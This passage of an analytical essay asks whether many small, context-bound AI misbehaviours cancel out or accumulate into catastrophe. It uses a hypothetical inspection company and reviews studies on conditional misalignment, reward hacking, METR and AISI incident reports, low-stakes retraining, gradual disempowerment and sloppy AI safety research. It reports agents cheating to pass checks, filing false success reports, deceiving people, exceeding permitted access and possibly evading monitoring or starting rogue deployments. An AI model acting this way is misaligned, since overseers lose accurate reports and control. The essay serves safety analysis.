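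The remaining property is *noticeability*. A fitness-seeker whose task ends this afternoon cannot put off cheating until a better opportunity next year, and it may not mind if someone catches it tomorrow. Developers should therefore see cheating early, some of it blatant. But the cheating may never look serious enough to make them stop and find a way to prevent it.

All three properties are weakest in what Redwood Research calls a *deployment influence-seeker*, which wants its own patterns of thought to stay in use. It has a reason to hide anything that might lead developers to retrain or withdraw it, which can include misbehaviour by other copies. Redwood Research also warns that a fitness-seeker's motives may change during use, so one that is safe at the start of deployment may not stay safe.

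### When many small actions cancel out

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much the argument depends on the third premise. Suppose AIs take 10,000 actions, each of which moves control over the world one unit towards the AIs or away from them.

If all 10,000 actions serve the aim of gaining control, the total is 10,000 units. If each action is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, independently of the others, the average total is zero. Any particular run will still usually end some distance from zero. The typical distance, measured by the standard deviation, is the square root of the number of actions, or 100 units. That is about 1% of what the same actions would achieve with a common aim.

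Now suppose that each action has a 51% chance of going towards the AIs and a 49% chance of going away. On average, 5,100 actions go one way and 4,900 the other, which leaves a drift of 200 units. Chance still moves the total by about 100 in either direction. The drift grows in proportion to the number of actions, while the scatter grows only with its square root:

| Number of actions | One aim | Random directions | Tilt of 51 to 49 |
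|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0, give or take 10 | 2, give or take 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0, give or take 100 | 200, give or take 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0, give or take 1,000 | 20,000, give or take 1,000 |

After 100 actions the tilt is lost in the noise. After a million it dominates, although no AI has pursued control as an aim.

Such a tilt could come from the usefulness of power. At Ostrand, an agent installing an update may ask for a wider login because it would save time, and an agent collecting sensor data may do the same the next day. Their drives are local and their tasks unrelated, but both ask for more access. An AI that forgets its previous goal with every new session could rediscover each time that more access helps. These gains add up only if they last and later agents can use them. If Ostrand cancels each login when the task ends, the next agent starts without the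 extra access.

A tilt can also go the other way. If developers give every session the same instruction to avoid acquiring access, and the AIs reliably obey, the odds might become 49 to 51 and the drift would be 200 units away from the AIs. Researchers have begun to measure how far the misaligned actions of current models scatter or lean one way.

Even without a lasting tilt, actions may fail to cancel if they are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 actions come in 100 batches of 100, and all the agents in a batch respond the same way to a shared event. Each batch is as likely to go one way as the other. The typical distance from zero is then 100 × √100, or 1,000 units, ten times the 100 units expected from independent actions. If a single event sets the direction of all 10,000 actions, the total is 10,000 units in one direction. Copies of one model that receive the same misleading instruction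 could behave like this, even if the resulting drive disappears an hour later.

The optimistic argument therefore works only if the drives are independent as well as local. Even if each drive is active only in certain situations, the resulting actions could still push in the same direction.

Cancellation also applies only to control, the quantity being summed. If an agent takes over a power station today and hands it back tomorrow, it has gained no lasting control, but a hospital may have lost electricity overnight. And the model gives every action the same small effect on control. If one action could move control by 20,000 units, it would outweigh the other 9,999 actions even if they all went the other way.

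## Do the misaligned actions of present models cancel out or point the same way?

Whether many small misaligned actions cancel out depends on how much they point the same way and how much they vary. Statisticians call the part of an error that repeats on every attempt *bias*, and the part that changes from one attempt to the next *variance*. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured both in language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* to learn whether capable AIs will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal.

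### Bias, variance and error incoherence

When an answer is a number, the average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance. *Error incoherence* is the variance divided by this total. It is 0 if a model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes average out to zero.

Suppose two models read the same pressure gauge at an Ostrand plant many times. Half of model A's readings are 14 units too low and the other half are 2 units too low. Half of model B's readings are 14 units too low and the other half are 2 units too high. Both models have an average squared error of (14² + 2²)/2 = 100.

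| | Average reading | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 too low | 64 | 36 | 100 | 0.36 |
| Model B | 6 too low | 36 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |

Model B is more incoherent, but its errors still accumulate because, as in the earlier model of sums, squared bias grows faster than variance as readings are added. The sum of n independent readings, each with bias b and variance v, has a squared bias of n²b² and a variance of nv, so its error incoherence is v/(v + nb²). If variance makes up 99% of the error in one reading, it makes up only about 1% of the error in the sum of 10,000.

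Low error incoherence also doesn't guarantee that errors add up. On a multiple-choice exam, a model might always wrongly choose B on one question and D on another. All of its error is bias, but the two mistakes share no direction. The optimistic argument depends on whether misaligned actions lean the same way across different tasks, whereas error incoherence only measures whether a model repeats its errors on the same task.

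### Longer reasoning and larger models

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the openly available Qwen3, so the models are more than a year old. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software (the SWE-bench benchmark), and answered questions about their own attitudes, such as how they felt about being disconnected. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. For multiple choice, the researchers replaced squared distance with a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which splits into bias and variance in a similar way.

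Their most robust finding is that errors become more incoherent as models reason for longer or take more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers compared longer-than-median attempts at each question with shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had substantially higher error incoherence. The same was true of software repairs when they compared attempts with many actions to attempts with few. However, telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

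They also tried averaging several answers from o4-mini to the same question, in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so the average of 32 answers had about 1/32 of the variance of a single answer, but bias did not change. Averaging is less useful for agents acting in the world, which often can't undo an action and try again.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but larger Llama 3 models were not more incoherent than smaller ones on the hardest questions.

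In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an *optimiser*, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b), a four-dimensional bowl with its lowest point at b. The matrix A made the bowl curve 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, which makes the lowest point harder to reach. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned to predict each step in 20,000 generated example paths. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own. Larger networks did better overall, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

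This is some evidence that sustained pursuit of a goal is hard to learn. But the networks were tiny, and they learned by copying single steps, not from a reward for reaching the bottom. Companies that train agents on long tasks reward the final result, which more strongly favors agents that notice when they have drifted and correct themselves.

Hägele and colleagues also reported a small survey from 2023, in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second. This may reflect how people use the two words more than it predicts how AI will fail.

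From this, the researchers infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such an AI would pose no threat of taking over, but the meltdown could still be a concentrated failure.

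### Does scatter in answers mean scatter in motives?

The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that "incoherence" has a technical meaning in the research that differs from its ordinary one. In the technical sense, a model that almost never makes mistakes is highly incoherent if its few mistakes vary, even though it could be very good at achieving its goals. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that the original publications made too much of the results for model size, since Gemma 3's error incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. It accepts that the researchers could fairly have reported that incoherence rises with task length.

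Hägele and colleagues partly agreed. They replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, and that they had overstated some of the implications, especially for superintelligence. They later changed "incoherence" to "error incoherence" and called their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence".

Their reply also mentions consistency among the errors within a single run, which they did not study. This kind of consistency probably matters more for the optimistic argument. Suppose an agent adopts a different bad goal in each run and pursues it until the run ends. Its errors would vary from run to run, so it would score as incoherent, but it could still make a sustained and dangerous effort in each run.

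A commenter on the critical post defended the research by arguing that a very capable AI with the wrong goal would usually know which action serves that goal best, so it should fail in the same way each time. An AI that kept choosing new goals at random would tend to lose track of them and act ineffectively. Varied failures are therefore at least weak evidence against a capable AI with one wrong goal. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is partly random, so varied behaviour can also be a sign of skill. The defence is also weaker for an agent that keeps notes, because it can hold on to a randomly chosen goal for as long as it can read its notes.

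Long attempts may scatter more than short ones because of the questions rather than the model. For some questions, a short argument may be able to make only one answer plausible, while a long argument could make several plausible. If so, any model's long attempts at those questions would scatter more. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for its difficulty but not for this effect.

The software tasks show most clearly how little error incoherence has to do with motives. Suppose an agent's code passes a test with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so for a single test it equals p, the pass rate. An agent that always fails the test scores 0 and an agent that passes nine times out of ten scores 0.9, whatever caused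 the failures.

This measure would record no error for an agent that found an improper way to pass the test. Ostrand's agents tended to do what made checks pass, and the measure would miss that tendency whenever they succeeded. Hägele and colleagues allow for something similar in theory. They divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that it would come to dominate wherever developers specify the objective badly. Every model trained on the same bad objective could then err in the same direction.

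Inconsistent actions can also serve a single motive, as when a burglar tries a different window every night. Asking a model the same question 30 times can't reveal such a motive, because the circumstances never change.

The questions about models' own attitudes are more relevant here. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between two opposite answers almost every time. They chose this example because it was among the most variable, and it doesn't fit well with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that models' stated preferences are highly consistent. Both results are only indirect evidence of what a model pursues.

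### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

More direct evidence for context-bound behaviour comes from *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a finished model further on chosen examples. Earlier experiments had shown that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in unrelated ways, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of preventing it. With all three, a model could behave well on standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the harmful training examples.

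The first method was to mix harmful examples with harmless ones. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

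The effect was larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 25% when they asked it to put its answers into a small template of computer code. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under the template was still 22.3%. The newer GPT-4.1 reached 43.3% and 31.2% under the same two conditions.

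The second method was to train the model on good behaviour afterwards, but even 10,000 good examples did not remove the misbehaviour that code-like prompts triggered. The third was *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting so that it doesn't learn to behave badly elsewhere. Later prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could then trigger misbehaviour, even if they meant the opposite. All three methods reduced how often the models misbehaved, so they are still useful to developers who know the methods' limits.

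In a November 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a related pattern with *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how developers score its work. Dubiński and colleagues cite the study as a case in which misalignment remained in some contexts after further training on human feedback. The study matters for released models because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own, whereas models trained on poisonous fish recipes exist only in experiments.

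These experiments support the second premise of the optimistic argument, that unwanted behaviour can come and go with the situation. They give less support to the third, that the resulting actions won't build on one another. If the trigger is a request for code, it will be present during most of the work of an agent that writes software. Every copy of the model would share the trigger, so thousands of copies could start misbehaving together. However, the misaligned answers were of many kinds, and the experiments don't show that they contributed to any common result.

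Good behaviour can depend on context too. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five openly available models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They made each request once in ordinary chat and once with tools the model could use, such as one for changing a student's grade. Qwen3-14B refused about 75% of the harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it took an unsafe action on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat. The other four models did so on 10% to 29% of the requests they had refused.

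Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but it was not especially careful. It used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those uses were unsafe. A safety reminder helped some models much more than others. It cut the unsafe share of refused requests from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with refusal. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when the model had tools. Restoring it prevented some of the unsafe actions, mostly because the model then used no tools. The weaker pattern therefore explains only part of the gap.

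The models were older, and the requests with tools mentioned the tools by name, so their wording differed from that of the requests without tools. The harmful aims also came from the users, so the experiment provides no evidence about the models' own drives. It is relevant to what Carlsmith calls inhibition, an agent's dislike of the means it would have to use. A model that refuses to tamper with records when asked in a chat window may not refuse when it is working in the records system, where it could do the damage.

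### A shared lean towards finishing the task

The broadest source of evidence on what recent agents do on their own initiative is the first Frontier Risk Report from METR, an organisation that assesses dangerous abilities in AI. METR published it in May 2026 after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report includes 44 incidents, according to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR collected them from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It then judged how far each agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended and how much the agent had done to avoid detection.

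According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents that faced hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the tasks or appear to have done so. Some runs on long tasks seemed successful only because the agent cheated. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

In these incidents, agents therefore clearly tended towards getting the task done, or marked as done, and showed no clear tendency to seek lasting control. The incidents do not show how often agents misbehave, because METR collected cases of misbehaviour rather than a random sample of everything agents did. They also include only what somebody noticed. METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, but that its quality varied and a determined person could disable or fool it. A quiet attempt to gather power might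 have gone unnoticed, although METR also found that agents were much worse at stealth and strategy than at engineering.

METR also judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. An agent might start one without wanting power, for example because extra copies would help it finish its work.

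The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across a more concentrated set of cases in July 2026, when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven different models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
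| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About 8% of all runs went wrong in this way, but the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 19 actions were not independent, because most belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused things that an earlier one had left online.

AISI concludes that the agents did all this to solve the challenge. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. None had been told to deceive anyone, yet one tried to trick real people because that looked like a way to finish. The agents' methods varied widely while their aim stayed the same, so counting their scattered outputs would be misleading.

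The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse and not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI is also unsure how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test. It found no evidence of real-world harm. The motive may carry over to ordinary use better than the rates do, because METR saw the same motive in different models on different tasks.

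A bias towards finishing tasks adds little to an AI's control over the world if any extra access it gains ends with each task. False reports of success are more likely to accumulate because nearly all of them err towards "passed", like Ostrand's inspection reports.

The harm would still add up even if the mistakes were evenly balanced. Suppose Ostrand's agents write 100,000 reports on safety valves, and 3% of the reports say a broken valve works while another 3% say a working valve is broken. The average error is zero, but Ostrand sends engineers to 3,000 working valves and leaves 3,000 broken ones in place.

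## When are small failures corrected, and when do they add up to a catastrophe?

Ostrand's 3,000 broken valves stay in place only until somebody finds out that the reports are unreliable. The company can then retrain its agents and send engineers back to the plants. Whether many small failures grow into a catastrophe therefore depends on whether people can recognise them as failures and how quickly they correct them.

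### How retraining limits the damage

Christiano's low-stakes setting describes precisely when correction works. It uses three quantities: ρ, the largest effect of one decision; k, the number of decisions before retraining takes effect; and T, the total number of decisions the AI makes. Christiano's goal is for the AI to do almost as well as an aligned AI of similar ability, with a total loss of order ρk√T. The loss may be some fixed multiple of this amount, which the examples below set to one.

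The first step in the argument is to calculate how much each mistake reduces the value of the outcome. Suppose an AI would achieve an outcome worth 100 if it behaved perfectly throughout, 97 if it got only the first decision wrong, and 92 if it got only the first two wrong. The first mistake reduces the value by 3 and the second by another 5, for a total loss of 8. The total loss is the sum of these reductions for any number of decisions, so developers can reduce it by improving decisions one at a time.

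The rest of the argument uses a result about *online learning*, in which a system keeps learning while it works. Developers repeatedly adjust the AI in the direction that would have reduced its recent losses. Under suitable conditions, the total loss then grows only with the square root of T, so the average loss per decision keeps falling. If ρ is 1 and k is 10, the bound looks like this:

| Decisions (T) | Bound on total loss | Largest possible loss | Bound as a share of the largest loss |
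|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

With only 100 decisions, the bound guarantees nothing, because an AI could get every one wrong and still satisfy it. The bound becomes useful once T is larger than k².

Now suppose that one of the 10,000 decisions is worth 10,000 units instead of 1. Since ρ is the largest effect of any decision, it rises to 10,000, and the bound becomes 10,000 × 10 × 100, or 10 million units. Only about 20,000 units are at stake in total, so the bound is useless. It is still useless after a million decisions, when the bound is 100 million units and about one million are at stake. Retraining can't undo a loss that has already happened, so decisions too large to correct afterwards need a separate argument.

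Even in a low-stakes setting, the formula can be a poor guide to actual losses. Ostrand's agents write 30,000 reports before retraining takes effect, so the bound would guarantee nothing until they had written 900 million, which would take about 2,500 years at 1,000 a day. The bound is so loose because it allows for circumstances that keep changing in the worst possible way. If one round of retraining fixed the agents permanently, the loss would stop at about ρk, or $6 million.

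Retraining can keep up with change because developers train the AI on the situations it actually meets, so they don't have to foresee every difficult one. When those situations change, the AI may do badly for a while, but when the stakes are low, those mistakes are tolerable. Retraining should also work against many context-bound drives. If a drive appears only when a prompt looks like computer code, the bad decisions it causes will be among the new training data. Dubiński and colleagues found that later training on good behaviour did not remove misbehaviour of this kind, but training on examples of the misbehaviour itself, marked as failures, would target the fault more directly.

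The proof requires the loss to be *convex*, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, so that every downhill path leads to the lowest point. It does not apply to neural networks, because their losses have many hollows and ridges, and small downhill steps can end in a poor solution. Christiano still expects something similar to hold, because the aligned AI in the comparison also cannot find whatever training fails to find. He thought the experiments he knew of broadly fitted this picture and said he would change his mind if later ones did not.

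Christiano also assumes that AIs cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. In his proof, he assumes that developers can calculate the true value of every decision, though he accepts that they can't, since the right decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years.

### When the score misses the harm

Suppose that 2% of Ostrand's 1,000 daily reports hide a fault, and that each hidden fault costs $200. If the agents' score reflects this cost, retraining will tend to reduce it. If the score reflects only whether the form is complete, hiding a fault doesn't lower an agent's score, so retraining has no signal to correct it. The company then loses $4,000 a day, or about $1.5 million a year, for as long as this continues. Under Christiano's bound, losses that the score measures grow no faster than √T, but losses that it misses can grow in proportion to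 T.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives a more concrete form to his warning that a low-stakes world could still deteriorate in tiny pieces. Its first part concerns the difference between goals that people can easily measure and the things they actually care about. Counting reported crimes is easier than knowing how much crime a policy has prevented, and persuading someone is easier than helping them find out what is true. Trial and error works well for the measurable goals. Machine learning allows far more trials, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue those goals and how well they can pursue what they care about.

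In his story, police forces use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. Eventually the AI does this by suppressing complaints and hiding police failures. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to use their profits to affect the world, their advisers only convince them that they have succeeded. These systems don't have to seek power to resist reform. A system that keeps the number of complaints low will work against a reform that would raise it.

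Christiano expects people to cope for a while by noticing such problems, improving the measures and banning the worst tricks. But as the systems grow more complicated, people can no longer design good measures themselves, so they hand that job to AIs too and then need a simple measure of how well those AIs do it. Large reforms eventually face opposition from "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

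There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People do get richer for a time, and the forces that take control from them look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The second part of his story is about AIs that do seek influence, and it ends more violently.

One objection to Christiano's story is that societies have dealt with misleading measures before. When police forces fail to record crimes, governments can survey the public about crimes they have suffered, and a burgled family knows it was burgled whatever the official figures are. I find the story least convincing for harms like burglary, which people feel quickly and can trace to a cause. I find it more convincing for slow or remote harms, such as corrosion inside a tank, and for cases in which the AI influences what people believe about their own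 situation.

Correction also becomes harder as people hand over more work. In an interview with Filan, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People who wanted to reverse this would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop them from trying. Only the second obstacle requires the AIs to resist. If nobody but the AIs knows how to run a city's water supply, the city can't switch them off without losing its water, even if they have never disobeyed an order. People might know about a fault for years before they could correct it.

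### Small disruptions and a final trigger

Christiano's story can end without any dramatic event, while Kasirzadeh's accumulative route ends when a trigger causes the collapse of a society that smaller disruptions have weakened. She compares the build-up of these disruptions to climate change, in which each emission has little effect by itself.

She divides the process into four steps:

1. A small disturbance starts somewhere, such as a software bug in one AI model.
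2. It spreads to other systems that depend on that model.
3. The effects compound, as when one AI builds on another's wrong answer, or a failed power station overloads its neighbours.
4. The whole system crosses a threshold, after which even a minor shock can change it abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

Her main example is set in 2040. AIs have replaced nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake images and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens closely, criminals break into household devices, and the world economy has split into two rival blocs.

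The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Because people no longer trust what they hear, governments struggle to restore order. AI errors that had seemed minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Countries busy with their own emergencies can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

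People cause much of this harm deliberately. Governments spy on their citizens, and small laboratories use AI to make more dangerous pathogens. Context-bound drives could still contribute. An assistant that learned to keep users talking might manipulate them, and trading systems might magnify each other's mistakes. But the example is mainly about how AIs affect society, regardless of their drives, and its final trigger is a concentrated failure.

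Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's societies are far more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a collapse could spread everywhere, but much weaker evidence that it would be permanent, since the world recovered from the worst disruption. A permanent collapse would need some further cause, such as the easily rediscovered weapon in Bostrom's example.

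She also answers the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She argues that this complexity is a reason to monitor how harms in different areas combine, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. But she accepts that researchers don't yet know which signs would show that a threshold was near. Until they do, it will be hard to tell whether a society that has survived several AI-related crises is becoming more fragile or learning to cope.

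### Losing influence while AIs do their jobs

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose their influence over society without any AI seizing it. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. For instance, a government that relies on workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, but it loses that reason if AIs do the work more cheaply.

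Competition then makes the change hard to stop. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that does not, and a state that slows the change may fall behind its rivals. Because these pressures reinforce one another across society, Kulveit and colleagues think people might fail to coordinate against them, even though the changes are gradual.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and traces it to many agents instead of one. In its version, companies adopt capable AIs widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. An AI that does exactly what its employer asks could contribute to every step. If so, the optimistic argument does not address this route, because that argument concerns only what AIs with unwanted drives might do.

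*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, disputes the economic step of the argument. People who lose their wages may still own companies, land and machines, and the owners would receive the income from AI labour. If the law allowed AIs to keep earnings, governments could tax those earnings at more than 50%. Few people own much, so this could produce extreme inequality, but some people would still be in control.

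The notes also question why the leaders of the main states and AI companies would let themselves lose power. There may be only a few dozen of them, and their AIs, if truthful, could warn them. The notes include a guess that AI is about ten times more likely to cause extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe than aligned AIs are to leave everyone powerless.

Defenders of the idea reply that people can keep ownership or official authority but lose the control that came with it. The United Kingdom's tax authority, for example, collects money in the King's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends it. This example only partly supports their case, because those who hold formal power tend to fight when someone tries to take it. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed.

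Context-bound drives matter most in a version described in the notes as more plausible, in which AIs are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. About twenty leading companies compete to sell AIs, and customers prefer the ones that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who want honest advice can still buy it, but they are a shrinking minority. An AI in this world could have a drive to please whoever is talking to it and no aim beyond the conversation. Each flattering answer would make its user slightly less likely to notice what was happening.

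### Do people notice and adapt in time?

According to the notes, society might respond better as the problem develops than it could today, because a slow process gives people time to understand it. People could also use powerful AIs to help, if those AIs were not working against them. Jedlička (2026) takes this objection further in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down.

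Jedlička's main evidence is historical. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, writers in the United States have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI may replace are highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than earlier workers. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to respond differently, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

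He overstates how much Kasirzadeh leaves out. She illustrates the accumulative route with a zigzag line that allows for partial recoveries, and she discusses a threshold beyond which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. They disagree mainly about how strong that feedback would be.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much depends on the rate of repair. Ostrand's agents hide about 600 new faults a month. If inspectors find and repair 10% of the remaining faults each month, the total levels off at 6,000, where repairs keep pace with new faults. If they find and repair only 1%, the total heads towards 60,000. Suppose the plants become dangerous at 20,000 faults. They never reach that number at the 10% rate, but they reach it in 41 months at the 1% rate, even though the agents behave the same way in both cases.

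The rate of repair could also fall, which could make the company unsafe even if the agents filed no more false reports than before. The rate might drop from 10% to 1% if the agents learned to choose more natural-looking false readings, or if Ostrand dismissed the engineers who knew what a healthy tank sounded like.

People can resist a change without correcting it. The machine-breakers noticed the change and fought it, but Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. He also explains that earlier choices can become hard to reverse once people have built businesses and routines around them. Even a country that succeeds in restricting AI may not stay safe, since *What failure looks like* includes states that do so and then fall behind economically and militarily.

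A strong reaction may itself do damage. Jedlička compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He uses the term *social singularity* for a break in society caused by people's expectations of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists. Social conflict could prevent a slow loss of control, but it could also become one of the shocks in Kasirzadeh's scenario. I think Jedlička argues successfully against a smooth and unopposed decline, but his argument gives less reason to expect that the opposition would fix the underlying problem.

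### Safety research that only looks sound

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that moderate misalignment may not last. People would assign millions of very capable AIs to solve alignment, and those AIs might work more than a hundred times faster than human researchers. If they were aligned enough to make some progress, they would help produce better-aligned successors, which would make further progress.

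Whether this works depends on the quality of the research. Redwood Research uses the term *Potemkin work* for output that looks good wherever people check it and is poor elsewhere. A fitness-seeker has no reason to do better, because its only goal is to do well on whatever people measure.

Safety research is especially vulnerable to poor work by AIs. Suppose developers ask an AI to find out whether a new model would behave well if it were much more powerful. The AI can produce a tidy report with dozens of tests, all of which the model passes, and nobody has the correct answer to compare it with. If the developers ask it to make the model better at programming, they can test whether the model solves more problems, so the AI must do real work to get a good score. Redwood Research therefore expects poor work to hold back safety research more than it holds back the research that makes AIs more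 capable.

Each flawed report by a researching AI might do little harm, but developers may rely on hundreds of them when they decide whether to build or deploy a stronger AI. They could go ahead with false confidence, and the new AI might be dangerous in ways that sound research would have revealed. If it caused a catastrophe, the researching AIs would have contributed without wanting one or gaining any power, and the stronger AI might have a completely different aim from theirs.

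An AI that does poor research may not be a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research notes that it might lack the skill, because training gives it little useful feedback on problems whose answers nobody can check. The danger would be similar either way, but the remedies would differ. An AI that lacks the skill would have to learn it, whereas a fitness-seeker already tries to do well on the measure, so a better measure might improve its work quickly. Developers might need only a few training examples, or just an honest description of what they will reward.

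The value of safety research done by AIs also depends on how much people rely on it. Poor work could be disastrous if developers expect AIs to solve the main safety problems for them. If developers instead plan to slow down and let people do the research, Redwood Research raises the possibility that sloppy AIs might even help by delaying progress in general, but adds that they could also make society as a whole worse at understanding what is going on.

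Researchers can also notice when a method fails in use. If an AI designs a filter, people can attack it and count how many dangerous requests get through. Potemkin work is most worrying for claims that are harder to test, such as how an AI will behave once it is more capable than any that exists. Redwood Research calls its analysis inherently speculative. Current models have habits such as playing down gaps in hard-to-check work, but these are only a mild version of what Redwood fears.

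### What the drives would have to share

AI agents whose drives are bound to a single context can cause a diffuse failure without sharing a goal, as with Ostrand's inspection reports. The harm accumulated in the plants, so the agents did not need a lasting memory or motive.

Small failures can add up even when they come from different kinds of drives, but their effects on something that matters must run in the same direction. At Ostrand, one agent may round a reading to pass a check, another may tell a manager what he wants to hear, and a third may stop an inspection early to save time. Each leaves the company with too favourable a picture of its plants, so it knows less about its own faults.

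To add up to a catastrophe, small failures also have to get past the same checks. Suppose a set of reports on valves contains 1,000 flaws, and three reviewers each miss 10% of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, all three will miss about one flaw in total. But if 50 of the flaws are of a type that every reviewer overlooks, perhaps because the reviewers are copies of the model that wrote the reports, about 51 will remain. Adding a hundred more reviewers like these would still leave 50. One engineer who opens the valves might find more of those 50 than all the extra reviewers would.

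People can interrupt this process without discovering every drive if they find a check that the drives were not shaped to satisfy. Ostrand could open a random sample of valves each month, regardless of their reported condition. If 3% of the valves marked as working were broken, the company would learn that its reports were unreliable long before it knew why. Such checks are harder to find when the question is whether a society still controls its institutions, or whether an untested AI will be safe.

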